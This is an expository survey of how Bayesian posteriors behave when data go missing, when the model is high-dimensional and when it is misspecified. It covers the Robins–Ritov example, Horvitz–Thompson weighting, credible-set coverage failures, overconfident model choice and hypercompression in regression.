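*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a simple version. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a population has some condition, but the test is expensive. The researcher records many covariates X for each person, such as age and medical history, and then flips a biased coin to decide whether to test them. The probability of a test is π(X), a function the researcher chose and therefore knows, and it is never below some positive number δ. Let R be 1 for people who are tested and 0 for the rest, and let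 Y be 1 for people who have the condition and 0 for the rest. Given X, the coin flip is independent of Y. The unknown function θ(X) is the share of people with covariates X who have the condition, and the target is its average over the population.

The standard solution is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from survey statistics:

$$\hat\psi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{R_iY_i}{\pi(X_i)}$$

Someone who had a one-in-ten chance of being tested counts as ten people. For a person with covariates X, the expected value of RY is π(X)θ(X), and dividing by π(X) leaves θ(X), so the estimator is right on average for every possible θ. By Hoeffding's inequality, if δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the estimate is within 0.14 of the target at least 95% of the time, and it is usually much closer.

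As an example, let half the population have π = θ = 0.9 and the other half π = θ = 0.1. The true average is 0.50. In a typical sample of 10,000, the numbers are:

| Group | People | Tested | Positive tests | Positive tests divided by π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π = θ = 0.9 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,050 | 4,500 |
| π = θ = 0.1 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 5,000 |

Among the people tested, 82% have the condition. Weighting by 1/π gives 5,000 out of 10,000, or 50%.

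### Why the posterior ignores the coin

If the covariates are uniformly distributed, the likelihood of the data is

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \pi(X_i)^{R_i}\,(1-\pi(X_i))^{1-R_i}\;\theta(X_i)^{R_iY_i}\,(1-\theta(X_i))^{R_i(1-Y_i)}.$$

The factors involving π are known constants that don't depend on θ, so normalizing the posterior cancels them. The posterior therefore doesn't depend on π unless the prior on θ does.

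That does no harm if the analyst knows which of the two groups each person is in. With a uniform prior on each group's rate, the posterior means are about 0.90 and 0.10, and their average is 0.50. Each group contains hundreds of test results, so its rate is easy to learn without π.

Now suppose the population is divided into a million equally common cells, one for each combination of covariates, with the values 0.9 and 0.1 scattered among them in no recognisable pattern. Among 10,000 people, only about 50 pairs share a cell. With 300 yes-or-no covariates there would be about $2\times10^{90}$ cells, and almost certainly no two people would share one. Test results then provide almost no information about individual cells, so any connection between tested and untested people has to come from the prior.

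If the prior makes the million rates independent and uniform, the tests provide no information about the untested cells. Those cells keep their prior mean of one half, and the posterior for the overall average stays within about 0.001 of 0.50 whatever the test results. That happens to be correct here, but the answer would be almost the same if the true average were 0.2. If the prior instead draws all the rates from a common distribution with an unknown mean, the tests do affect the estimates for untested cells, but the model treats the tested cells as typical of the rest. The 95% credible interval for the overall average then runs from 0.81 to 0.83, and more data would only narrow it around 0.82 until many people shared cells.

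With finitely many cells, the posterior eventually converges on the truth, as *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) points out, but only after most cells have been tested. In this example, ten million people would give an average of one test in each cell with π = 0.1.

Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent, which means that at any sample size there is some θ for which it is badly wrong. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, by Ritov, Bickel, Gamst and Kleijn, contains a short proof of a closely related result. The proof divides the population into far more cells than there are people in the sample, and sets π to 3/4 in a random half of each cell and 1/4 in the other half. It then compares the case where θ is 5/8 everywhere with the case where θ equals π everywhere and so averages 1/2. In both cases, to someone who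 doesn't know π, a person from a cell not yet sampled has a 1/2 chance of being tested and a 5/16 chance of being tested and positive. Someone who doesn't know π therefore can't tell from the data whether the average is 5/8 or 1/2. Someone who knows π can easily tell, because in the second case, among people who are tested, those with π = 3/4 are positive three times as often as the others.

A Bayesian whose prior on θ doesn't depend on π is in the same position as someone who doesn't know π. Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014), in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, argue that such a prior is often reasonable. In their example, a health insurer hires the world's leading heart expert to estimate how many members will have a heart attack next year. The data come from a general epidemiologist who oversampled people he thought were at high risk. Learning his sampling probabilities,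 π, would not change the expert's view of anyone's risk, since he knows less about heart risk than she does. She may still expect π and θ to be correlated across patients, because he has read the literature. If she suspected he knew something she didn't, she could question him about heart risk until he had nothing to add, and then she would learn nothing new from π.

According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Wasserman concluded that good performance in repeated samples severely conflicts, in this example, with the likelihood principle, the rule that the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data.

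### Bayesian replies

The economist Christopher Sims pointed out that the prior puts no smoothness on θ. If people with similar covariates have similar rates, each test provides information about untested people nearby. This works with a few covariates. *Asymptotics of Nonparametric Estimation under general non-monotone MAR missingness*, a 2026 paper, extends the general contraction theorems to posteriors that ignore how values went missing, provided that the chance of a value being missing depends only on what was observed. But those theorems require limited complexity, and the required smoothness grows with the number of covariates. Ray and van der Vaart (2018), in *Semiparametric Bayesian causal inference*, cite a sharp condition for estimating the average with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ when π is unknown. Roughly, the numbers of derivatives of θ and 1/π must average at least a quarter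 of the number of covariates. With 300 continuous covariates, they must average at least 75, and nobody could plausibly claim to know that this holds for heart disease.

Sims also proposed replacing each person's data with the single number RY/π and modelling those numbers. The posterior then closely follows the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, but Robins and Wasserman find it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) describes another of Sims's proposals, which groups people into bands by π and gives each band its own rate. In the scrambled example, this recreates the two groups and gives 0.50. It works because π is a single number per person, however many covariates there are, and because each band contains plenty of tests.

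Harmeling and Toussaint (2007), in *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem*, extended the model of how the data arise and derived several estimators, some very similar to Horvitz–Thompson. The version that Datta and Polson review has normally distributed outcomes and cell means that share an unknown centre. Its posterior mean is nearly the plain average of the observed outcomes, so with the averages in the example it would give 0.82. The same bias affects a model by Li with yes-or-no outcomes, where Datta and Polson show that the estimate tends to the true average plus

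$$\frac{\text{covariance of }\theta\text{ and }\pi}{\text{mean of }\pi}=\frac{0.16}{0.5}=0.32.$$

If θ and π are unrelated, ignoring π can give a more accurate estimate. In one of Datta and Polson's simulations, with 1,000 cells and 100 people, Li's estimator had about a fifth of the mean squared error of Horvitz–Thompson. Weighting can also give very inaccurate estimates when some probabilities are tiny. Datta and Polson retell Debabrata Basu's story of a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. He picks the average-sized Sambo with probability 99%, and the other 49 split the remaining 1% equally. If he draws Jumbo, the largest, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator's guarantee depends on δ, which is 1/4,900 here.

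Ritov and his co-authors built π into the prior, following a suggestion by Harmeling and Toussaint. The prior mean of θ in a cell is

$$\frac{e^{\tau/\pi}}{1+e^{\tau/\pi}},$$

with one unknown number τ for the whole population. The value of τ that fits the data best is the one for which the average of these means agrees closely with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. In the two-group example that value is τ = 0. The average comes out at 0.50, as it should, but the fitted rate is also 0.50 in each group, where the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* acknowledges this weakness: the prior gives inconsistent answers to other questions, such as the rate among people with high π.

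Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, argues more generally that the Bayesian procedures that work well in such problems use priors that depend on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate, so these priors can't represent one person's beliefs about the world. Robins and Wasserman call choosing priors this way "frequentist pursuit" and see no harm in it, but ask why anyone would bother when the weighted average is available directly.

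*On that example of Robins and Ritov* defends a prior that ignores π, in a version with normally distributed outcomes. The analyst computes the posterior for each cell, uses it to simulate new samples under the known π, and estimates the average from them. The resulting estimate resembles Horvitz–Thompson, except that the prior first shrinks each cell's outcome towards zero. When each cell has been observed only once, a prior with the same variance as the noise halves every outcome and therefore the estimate, although the post treats this shrinkage as a small correction. The estimate is close to Horvitz–Thompson only if the prior is very wide.

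### Credible sets that miss the truth

Credible sets can also fail when no data are missing and the model is well-specified. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives credible sets the right coverage in smooth finite-dimensional models, but Dennis Cox in 1993 and Freedman in 1999 showed that it does not hold in some of the simplest infinite-dimensional ones.

Describe an unknown function by an infinite list of coefficients $\beta_1,\beta_2,\dots$, each measured with independent normal noise of variance 1/n:

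$$X_i=\beta_i+\varepsilon_i/\sqrt n$$

Suppose the prior makes the coefficients $\beta_i$ independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/i. The posterior mean of $\beta_i$ is then $X_i$ multiplied by $n/(n+i^2)$. The first few coefficients hardly shrink, but the one at i = √n shrinks by half. However large n is, the prior counts as much as the data for some coefficients.

With n = 10,000, the ball around the posterior mean that holds 95% of the posterior has a radius of about 0.133. Suppose every true coefficient is 1.41/i, or 1.41 prior standard deviations from zero, which would be unremarkable for a single coefficient. The distance from the posterior mean to the truth is then typically 0.153, and the ball misses the truth in practically every dataset. The posterior is still consistent, since the radius and the distance both shrink to zero as n grows. The ball is too small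 because its squared radius depends on a sum over many coefficients, and that sum is almost certain under the prior even though each coefficient is uncertain.

Cox studied regression with a smooth Gaussian prior and truths drawn from that prior. The coverage of various credible regions tends to be above the nominal level, but with probability 1 it also falls arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many sample sizes, so Doob's theorem has no counterpart for coverage.

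The posterior can do worse on a single weighted sum of the coefficients. Let the truth be $\beta_i=1/i$, so that each coefficient has the size expected under the prior, and let the target be $\sum_i i^{-3/4}\beta_i$. Adding up the measurements with the same weights gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1.6/√n. The posterior mean is too low by 3.5 posterior standard deviations when n = 10,000 and by 6.0 when n is a million. The posterior's 95% interval covers the truth about 6% of the time at n = 10,000 and almost never at a million. The error arises because the posterior mean shrinks every coefficient a little towards zero. Under the prior, positive and negative coefficients are equally likely, so these small errors should mostly cancel. Here the coefficients are all positive, so the errors have the same sign and add up.

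Ritov and his co-authors prove that no prior avoids this entirely. For any prior that satisfies a bound such as $|\beta_i|\le i^{-\alpha}$ with α > 1/2, there is a true function and a weighted sum for which the posterior mean's error is much larger than $1/\sqrt n$. This happens only when the weights are aligned with the coefficients, much as π is with θ in the missing-data example.

### Repairs that use π

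*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) gives a Bayesian reason to let the prior depend on π. "Ignorability" refers to the conditions that allow an analyst to ignore how data went missing, and one of them is that the priors on θ and π are independent. Selection bias is the difference between the average among tested people and the average overall. In high dimensions, independence makes a large selection bias very improbable under the prior, because two independently drawn functions are almost always nearly uncorrelated. With a million independent, uniform rates and the π of the example, the prior standard deviation of the selection bias is about 0.0002, and the actual bias of 0.32 is about 1,400 standard deviations away. Extra covariates create more cells and make the prior even narrower, though measuring another covariate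 is no reason to expect less selection bias.

This also explains how the posterior can fail without violating Doob's theorem. Ritov proves that if a uniformly consistent estimator exists, as it does here, then the posterior under any prior is close to the truth except on a set of truths whose prior probability vanishes. Under an independent prior, that set can include every θ that is substantially correlated with π.

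The heart expert can therefore keep her independent prior only if she is practically certain that her errors about risk are unrelated to the epidemiologist's choices. Questioning him removes one reason for doubt, but two rough functions can still be correlated by chance. Anyone who takes selection bias seriously has a reason to use a prior that depends on π, so Linero's argument seems to answer the objection that such a prior must be an imitation of frequentist methods. The argument does not show which form the dependence should take.

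Linero tested the idea by simulating studies of an exposure's effect, with 200 people and 1,000 covariates. In 200 datasets with moderate selection bias, the 95% credible intervals from an independent prior contained the true effect 12% of the time, and with stronger bias they never contained it. Linero then added one covariate to the outcome model, the exposure level predicted from all the other covariates. Coverage rose to 95% with moderate bias and 96% with stronger bias. When there was no selection bias, adding the covariate made the estimates less accurate, with a typical error of 0.11 compared with 0.08 under the independent prior.

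Ray and van der Vaart prove that a similar repair works for yes-or-no outcomes. They start from a Gaussian process, a standard prior over smooth functions, and add a random multiple of 1/π, estimating π if it is unknown. Small errors in θ affect the average most in the direction 1/π, and the extra term lets the data correct errors in that direction. Independent priors can also give valid credible intervals, but only under stricter smoothness conditions. With the repair, a smoother θ can compensate for a rougher π.

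Another approach leaves the prior alone and corrects the posterior afterwards. In *Semiparametric posterior corrections* (2023), Yiu and colleagues propose a one-step correction, which in the missing-data problem replaces the average of each θ drawn from the posterior with

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\theta(X_i)+\frac{R_i\,(Y_i-\theta(X_i))}{\pi(X_i)}\right].$$

The second term measures how far the test results differ from θ, weighted by 1/π. The method also puts random weights on the people, so the spread of the corrected draws reflects sampling error. In the two-group example, a posterior concentrated on 0.82 for everyone overestimates the low group by 0.72 and underestimates the high group by 0.08. The weighted differences average −0.32, which brings the estimate to 0.50. With a known π, the correction is right on average for any fixed θ, and a good model of θ only reduces the noise. If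 the analyst must estimate π, large errors in both π and θ can still bias the result.

The correction must be derived separately for each target. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) does this for mediation analysis, which asks how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The uncorrected posterior comes from a flexible model of the whole data distribution. The model's smoothing bias typically shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, so the posterior's credible intervals may not cover the truth at the stated rate. The paper proves that the corrected posterior has valid intervals and the smallest possible variance in large samples.

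## What a posterior converges to when every hypothesis is false

In all the failures so far, the truth lay in the prior's support, at least in the weak sense. In a misspecified model every hypothesis is false, but the posterior often still converges on the KL-closest one, as it did for the alternating coin, because the ratio of that hypothesis's likelihood to any other's grows exponentially. If there are finitely many hypotheses and one is strictly closest, its posterior probability tends to 1.

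The posterior's limit is harder to determine when the list of hypotheses is longer or when hypotheses tie. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain several hypotheses, and gave an example where it never settles into a fixed distribution over that set. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for convergence to a single point. Exponential models, which include the coin and the normal distribution, need only mild assumptions for this convergence.

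The KL-closest hypothesis can be what the analyst wants. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) consider estimating an unknown regression function with a model that wrongly assumes normal errors. Under their conditions, the posterior still converges to the true regression function, just as least squares works without normal errors.

### Why convergence needs stronger conditions

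Let $f_\star$ denote the truth and $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the KL-closest hypothesis. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem has the same two conditions as Schwartz's, one on prior mass and one on tests, but both now concern $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$ instead of $f_\star$, and the condition on tests is the difficult one.

Schwartz's proof uses the fact that the likelihood ratio $f(X)/f_\star(X)$ has an expected value of at most 1 when the data come from $f_\star$. Under misspecification, the relevant ratio is $f(X)/f_{\mathrm{KL}}(X)$, whose expected value can be larger than 1 or even infinite. Suppose the hypotheses are normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean θ, while the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The KL-closest mean is 0, and the expected log-likelihood per observation is half a nat lower at θ = 1 than at θ = 0. Yet the expected likelihood ratio of θ = 1 against θ = 0 is $e^{1.5}$,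 or about 4.5, because rare, large positive observations make the ratio very large.

Raising the ratio to a small power limits the effect of those rare observations. The square root, which leads to Hellinger distance, isn't enough here, since its expected value is still 1.28. The power 1/8 lowers the expected value to 0.97, so the evidence against θ = 1 accumulates reliably. Kleijn and van der Vaart require some such power to bring the expected value below 1 for every hypothesis at a distance from $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$. They also require finitely many convex sets to cover the hypotheses at each distance, where a convex set contains every average of its members. The condition on the expected value must hold for those averages too, even if they are not in the model. It fails if an average predicts better than $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and in some models where this happens, the posterior never reaches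 $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

A convex model avoids much of this trouble. If every average of hypotheses is itself a hypothesis, no average can predict better than $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the expected likelihood ratio is again at most 1. Mixtures of normal distributions, for example, form a convex model. With a Dirichlet process prior on the component means, the posterior contracts around the KL-closest mixture at the rate $\ln n/\sqrt n$ if the means are restricted to a bounded interval and the true density is everywhere at most a constant multiple of that mixture's density.

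### The right centre and the wrong width

In smooth models with finitely many parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe the posterior's shape as well. They assume a unique KL-closest parameter value, $\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a prior density that is positive and continuous around it, and suitable tests, which exist if the parameter set is closed and bounded and the model is continuous enough. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate. For a single parameter, the posterior variance and the variance of the estimate across repeated samples are approximately

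$$\text{posterior variance}=\frac{1}{nV},\qquad \text{sampling variance}=\frac{J}{nV^2}.$$

Here V is the curvature of the KL divergence at $\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. With several parameters, V and J become matrices and the second formula becomes $V^{-1}JV^{-1}/n$, which statisticians call the sandwich because J is between two copies of $V^{-1}$. In a well-specified model J equals V, so the two variances agree and credible sets have the right coverage, but the variances usually differ when the model is misspecified.

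If the model assumes normal data with variance 1, then V = 1 and J is the data's actual variance. The posterior's 95% interval for the mean is the estimate plus or minus $1.96/\sqrt n$, whatever that variance is.

| True standard deviation | Margin needed for 95% coverage | Actual coverage of the posterior's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.98/\sqrt n$ | 99.99% |
| 1 | $1.96/\sqrt n$ | 95% |
| 2 | $3.92/\sqrt n$ | 67% |
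| 10 | $19.6/\sqrt n$ | 16% |

More data don't help, because both margins shrink at the same rate. An analyst could fix this example by estimating the variance, but that requires knowing which assumption is wrong. Even an interval with the right width would still be an interval for $\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the true mean here but in other models may not be a quantity the analyst cares about.

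For large models, analysts use approximations such as variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with a distribution that is easier to compute. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that this distribution also centres on the KL-closest value. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) extends the normal approximation to hierarchical models, in which the parameters of different groups come from a common distribution.

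### Two wrong coins

Ties between hypotheses lead to worse overconfidence. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two hypotheses, one giving heads a chance of 0.4 and the other 0.6, each with prior probability one half. Both have the same KL divergence from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5:

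$$\frac{P(0.6\mid\text{data})}{P(0.4\mid\text{data})}=1.5^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

The log-odds are therefore a random walk with steps of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, up or down with equal probability. The walk has no drift toward zero, and its typical distance from zero grows like $\sqrt n$. One hypothesis has more than 99% of the posterior probability whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ by 12 or more.

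| Tosses | Typical difference between heads and tails | Odds at that difference | Samples in which one hypothesis gets more than 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 430,000 to 1 | 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 | 91.2% |
| 100,000 | 316 | $4\times10^{55}$ to 1 | 97.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $10^{176}$ to 1 | 99.1% |

The posterior is equally likely to concentrate on either hypothesis, and it keeps switching between them as the sample grows. Doubling a large sample has about a 25% chance of reversing which hypothesis is more probable, usually with near-certainty both times. Forecasts also suffer, because the posterior predictive chance of heads ends up near 40% or 60%, whereas in Barron's example the errors of the false hypotheses cancelled out in the average.

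The data contain strong evidence that both hypotheses are false. If 5,050 of 10,000 tosses come up heads, the result is about $10^{80}$ times as probable for a fair coin as under the favoured hypothesis of 0.6, which predicts about 6,000 heads with a standard deviation of about 50. But the posterior only compares the two hypotheses with each other, and its odds are correct given that one of them is true. An analyst who checked whether the favoured hypothesis fits the data would reject it.

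Near-ties have effects similar to those of exact ties in finite samples. If the hypotheses are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth, and its posterior probability eventually converges to 1. But Yang and Zhu find that after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of samples. The chance of this exceeds 1% at sample sizes from 36 to 11,611. This happens because the two hypotheses err in opposite directions. If they are 0.4 and 0.42, both err in the same direction, so evidence against the first tends to favour the second, and the less wrong hypothesis dominates.

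Yang and Zhu show that when models tie, the outcome depends on whether they make different predictions at their best-fitting parameter values. If they do, the posterior goes to one extreme or the other, as with the coins. If they don't, the posterior probability varies from sample to sample and need not be extreme. For example, suppose a balance has no bias, but in one model its bias is negative and in the other positive, with the size unknown in both. Both models fit best with a bias of zero. If they use the correct error variance, the posterior probability of a negative bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across large samples, so one model gets more than 99% in only 2% of them. If they use a standard deviation that is a third of the true value, this happens in 44% of samples. The posterior for the bias is then a third as wide as it should be, so the width problem now affects the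 choice between models. This does less harm than in the coin example, because the estimated bias is tiny under either model.

### Evolutionary trees

Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer from DNA how species are related. Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why the posterior often gives a single tree a probability close to 100%. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, of five great apes, gave its tree a probability of 99.99% from 739 DNA sites. Some of this confidence must be misplaced, because the same data can lead to near-certainty in conflicting trees when researchers change the evolutionary model or the choice of species.

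In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated DNA for four species from a known tree, with some sites mutating faster than others, and analysed it with a model that assumed equal rates. Every candidate tree was therefore false as a statistical model, although the true tree was the least wrong. The internal branch that distinguished the true tree from the others was one hundredth as long as the branches leading to the four species. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each sequence length.

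| DNA sites | Datasets in which a wrong tree got more than 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

As the dataset grew, the errors first became more common and then disappeared. A researcher with 10,000 sites can't tell from the posterior whether the dataset is long enough to avoid them.

A rival explanation is that neighbouring sites evolve together and so carry less information than the model assumes. Yang and Zhu reply that this should cause more trouble in protein-coding genes than in the rest of the genome, whereas the evidence suggests the opposite. That counts against it as the whole explanation, though both mechanisms could operate at once. Giving some prior probability to a tree in which all the species split at the same moment would resolve the simulated ties, much as adding a fair coin would, but such a tree may not make biological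 sense.

### What makes the choice so unstable

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, calculate how much the evidence varies between samples when two linear regression models compete. Both models assume the same noise variance. Let r be the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. Let Δ be the sum of squared differences between the two models' best predictions, in units of the assumed variance, and let D be roughly the number of parameters that the models don't share. The log of the Bayes factor, which is the factor by which the data change the odds between the models, then has variance

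$$r\,\Delta+\tfrac12\,r^2D.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 observations, and the models' best predictions differ by a fifth of the assumed noise standard deviation at each one. Then Δ = 400, and with r = 1 the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 20 nats. If the models are equally complex and equally close to the truth, the log Bayes factor averages zero, but a typical sample favours one of them by a factor of hundreds of millions. If the true noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, r is 4 and the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor doubles to 40 nats. A hundred unshared parameters alone would give a standard deviation of 7 nats when r = 1, enough for odds of about 1,000 to 1, so it is safer to compare models that share most of their predictors.

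The formula has no term for how far the models are from the truth, but that distance matters indirectly, because two models that are both close to the truth can't be far from each other.

Oelrich and colleagues also looked for this instability in published research. They examined nine versions of a macroeconomic model by Smets and Wouters that is the usual starting point for the models central banks use. On the original data, one version had a posterior probability of 99%. They then built 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of the original time series. In 35% of these, a single version had a posterior probability above 99%, but it was not always the same one, and five different versions reached that level. In a brain-imaging study of 25 people that compared three regions as the one receiving the sound of speech, one region had a posterior probability of almost 1, yet some resampled datasets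 conclusively supported another. Nobody knows the true model in either case, so these results don't prove that the original choice was wrong. They show that a slightly different sample could have produced equal confidence in a different choice.

### The posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem

If every hypothesis is false, it is unclear what the posterior probability of a hypothesis means. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews an interpretation that doesn't require a true hypothesis. Among all distributions q over the parameters, the posterior is the one that minimises

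$$E_{\theta\sim q}\left[-\ln p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\right]+\mathrm{KL}(q,\text{prior}).$$

The first term is the log loss of the hypotheses on the data, averaged over q, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. According to Jewson, the posterior remains valid if one accepts this as the right way to score candidate beliefs. One reason to accept it is that the penalty makes the result the same whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. Another is that the log loss is the only score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened and is best, on average, when one reports the true distribution.

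This justifies updating with a model one knows to be false, but it doesn't correct the width of credible sets. Many proposed corrections give the likelihood less weight.

The KL-closest hypothesis can also describe most of the data poorly. Log loss grows without limit as the probability a hypothesis assigns to an observation approaches zero, so a few outliers can determine which hypothesis is closest. If 99% of the values are spread around 0 and 1% lie near 1,000, perhaps because of recording errors, the closest normal distribution with variance 1 is centred near 10, where there are hardly any data. With a heavier-tailed model, or a loss function less sensitive to outliers, the centre of the best fit would stay near 0.

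In the two-coin example, the overconfident posterior is optimal under the optimisation view. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, putting all the probability on 0.6 instead of splitting it evenly lowers the first term by 20 nats and raises the penalty by only 0.69. The criterion averages the losses of the separate hypotheses, so it doesn't take into account that an even split forecasts a fair coin perfectly. Jewson points to recent work on predictive versions of the criterion. A version that scored the averaged forecast would put a weight of about 52.5% on 0.6, which gives heads a 50.5% chance, the share observed. But that weight would only be a means of producing forecasts and could not be read as the probability that the coin's chance of heads is 0.6.

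## How misspecified posteriors overfit in regression and classification

The posterior in the two-coin example kept switching between the hypotheses because neither was closer to the truth. But a misspecified posterior can also fail when one hypothesis is clearly the closest, is simpler than its rivals and has a large prior probability. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) demonstrates this failure in ordinary linear regression, where the posterior moved to more and more complicated hypotheses as data came in.

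### Perfect data points that do harm

In the simplest version of the experiment, the input is a number between −1 and 1, and the true regression function is zero everywhere. Each observation depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, the input is uniformly distributed and the output is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1/20. On tails, the input and the output are both exactly 0. The hypotheses are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each paired with a noise variance that is the same at every input.

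The model misspecifies only the noise, which vanishes at input 0. It contains the true curve, the flat line at zero. The KL-closest hypothesis is this line with a variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. No other hypothesis has a smaller squared error, and its variance equals its actual mean squared error, so it also correctly reflects its accuracy. A posterior that converged on this hypothesis would give an analyst the true regression function.

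Grünwald and van Ommen show the result for 100 observations, about 50 of them at (0, 0). The posterior mean swings above and below the true line, less than a least-squares fit does but enough to predict badly. Including the points at (0, 0) makes the estimate worse, even though they lie exactly on the true line. When the researchers removed these points, the same method performed very well on the rest.

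The main experiment has many inputs instead of one. The output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise, and again about half of the observations are zero in every coordinate. The models use the first p inputs, with p from 0 to 50, and the prior on p falls only a little faster than 1/p. In a control experiment, every observation has noise with variance 1/40, so the model is correct. The posterior then finds the right four inputs and predicts well, and raising the maximum p from 50 to 100 makes almost no difference.

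When Grünwald and van Ommen included the perfect points and averaged over 30 runs, the most probable model under standard Bayes used too many inputs, the squared error was far above the best achievable, and the posterior was overconfident about how small that error was. Standard Bayes recovered only at very large sample sizes, which were much larger when the maximum p was 100. Since half of the observations contain almost no information about the coefficients, a good method should need about twice as much data as in the control experiment. SafeBayes, a modified form of Bayesian inference, needed about that much, but standard Bayes needed far more.

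### Hypercompression

The perfect points cause overfitting because a hypothesis with a small noise variance gives them a very high probability density. With the flat line, a small variance would make the noisy observations extremely improbable. But a curve with about as many coefficients as there are noisy observations can pass close to all of them, so it can have a tiny variance without making them improbable. Many such curves fit any given sample, and they differ between the observed inputs.

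To illustrate the effect on forecasts, suppose that every curve in the posterior passes through zero at input 0 and has a noise variance of 1/400. At all other inputs, the curves' heights vary enough around zero that the averaged forecast has a variance of 1/20, the same as the true distribution. The table gives the expected log density of a new observation in nats, where higher is better.

| Forecast | Perfect point | Noisy point | Average |
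|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line with variance 1/40 (KL-closest) | 0.93 | −0.07 | 0.43 |
| A single wiggly curve with variance 1/400 | 2.08 | −17.4 | −7.7 |
| Average over many wiggly curves | 2.08 | 0.08 | 1.08 |

Each wiggly curve loses about 8 nats per observation compared with the flat line, because its forecast is confident and wrong at every new noisy point. The average of their forecasts gains 0.65 nats per observation. This average is narrow at input 0, where the curves agree, and broad elsewhere, where they disagree. The true distribution has this shape, but no single hypothesis does. Grünwald and van Ommen plotted the variance of the posterior predictive distribution after 50 observations and found the same dip at input 0.

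In the real experiment, all the curves were fitted to the same noisy points, so they share some errors and their average is off-centre too. The forecast can still have a low log loss. In the illustration, if the centre of the forecast were typically off by one standard deviation of the noise, and the forecast were wide enough to allow for this, it would gain 0.48 nats per observation over the flat line, but its squared error would be twice as large.

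Mixing can help here because the model is not convex. Although an average of two linear functions is linear, an average of two normal densities with different means is not normal and may have two peaks. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when some average of hypotheses is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. The posterior predictive distribution can then have a lower log loss on the data than the KL-closest hypothesis by mixing hypotheses that are each much worse. They call this *hypercompression*, a term from information theory, where a lower log loss means that the data can be stored in fewer bits.

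The predictive bound still holds, and limits how far the total log loss of the Bayesian forecasts can exceed that of the KL-closest hypothesis. Under hypercompression, the forecasts satisfy the bound because the mixture has lower log loss than that hypothesis, rather than because the posterior concentrates around it, as one would expect. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the prior puts enough mass near the KL-closest hypothesis, the posterior can fail to concentrate around that hypothesis only when hypercompression occurs.

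Bayes' theorem makes the connection exact when the KL-closest hypothesis has positive prior probability. If the mixture leads it by K nats in total log loss, then

$$\text{posterior probability}=\text{prior probability}\times e^{-K}.$$

In one run of the main experiment, the lead over the KL-closest hypothesis was more than 30 nats after about 90 observations. That lead would reduce a prior probability of one half on the KL-closest hypothesis to less than one in ten trillion. If this hypothesis were true, the chance of it falling 30 nats behind by then would be at most $e^{-30}$, so the data are overwhelming evidence that the model or the prior is wrong.

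The behaviour changed at about 100 observations. By then there were about 50 noisy points, roughly as many as the largest model has coefficients, so the curves could no longer pass close to all of them. This probably explains why recovery takes longer when the maximum p is 100. It also suggests that without a maximum the posterior might never recover. Grünwald and van Ommen draw that conclusion from their experiments but say they haven't proved it. They add that their model violates one of the weakest known conditions for consistency under misspecification. This is suggestive but doesn't prove inconsistency, because such conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

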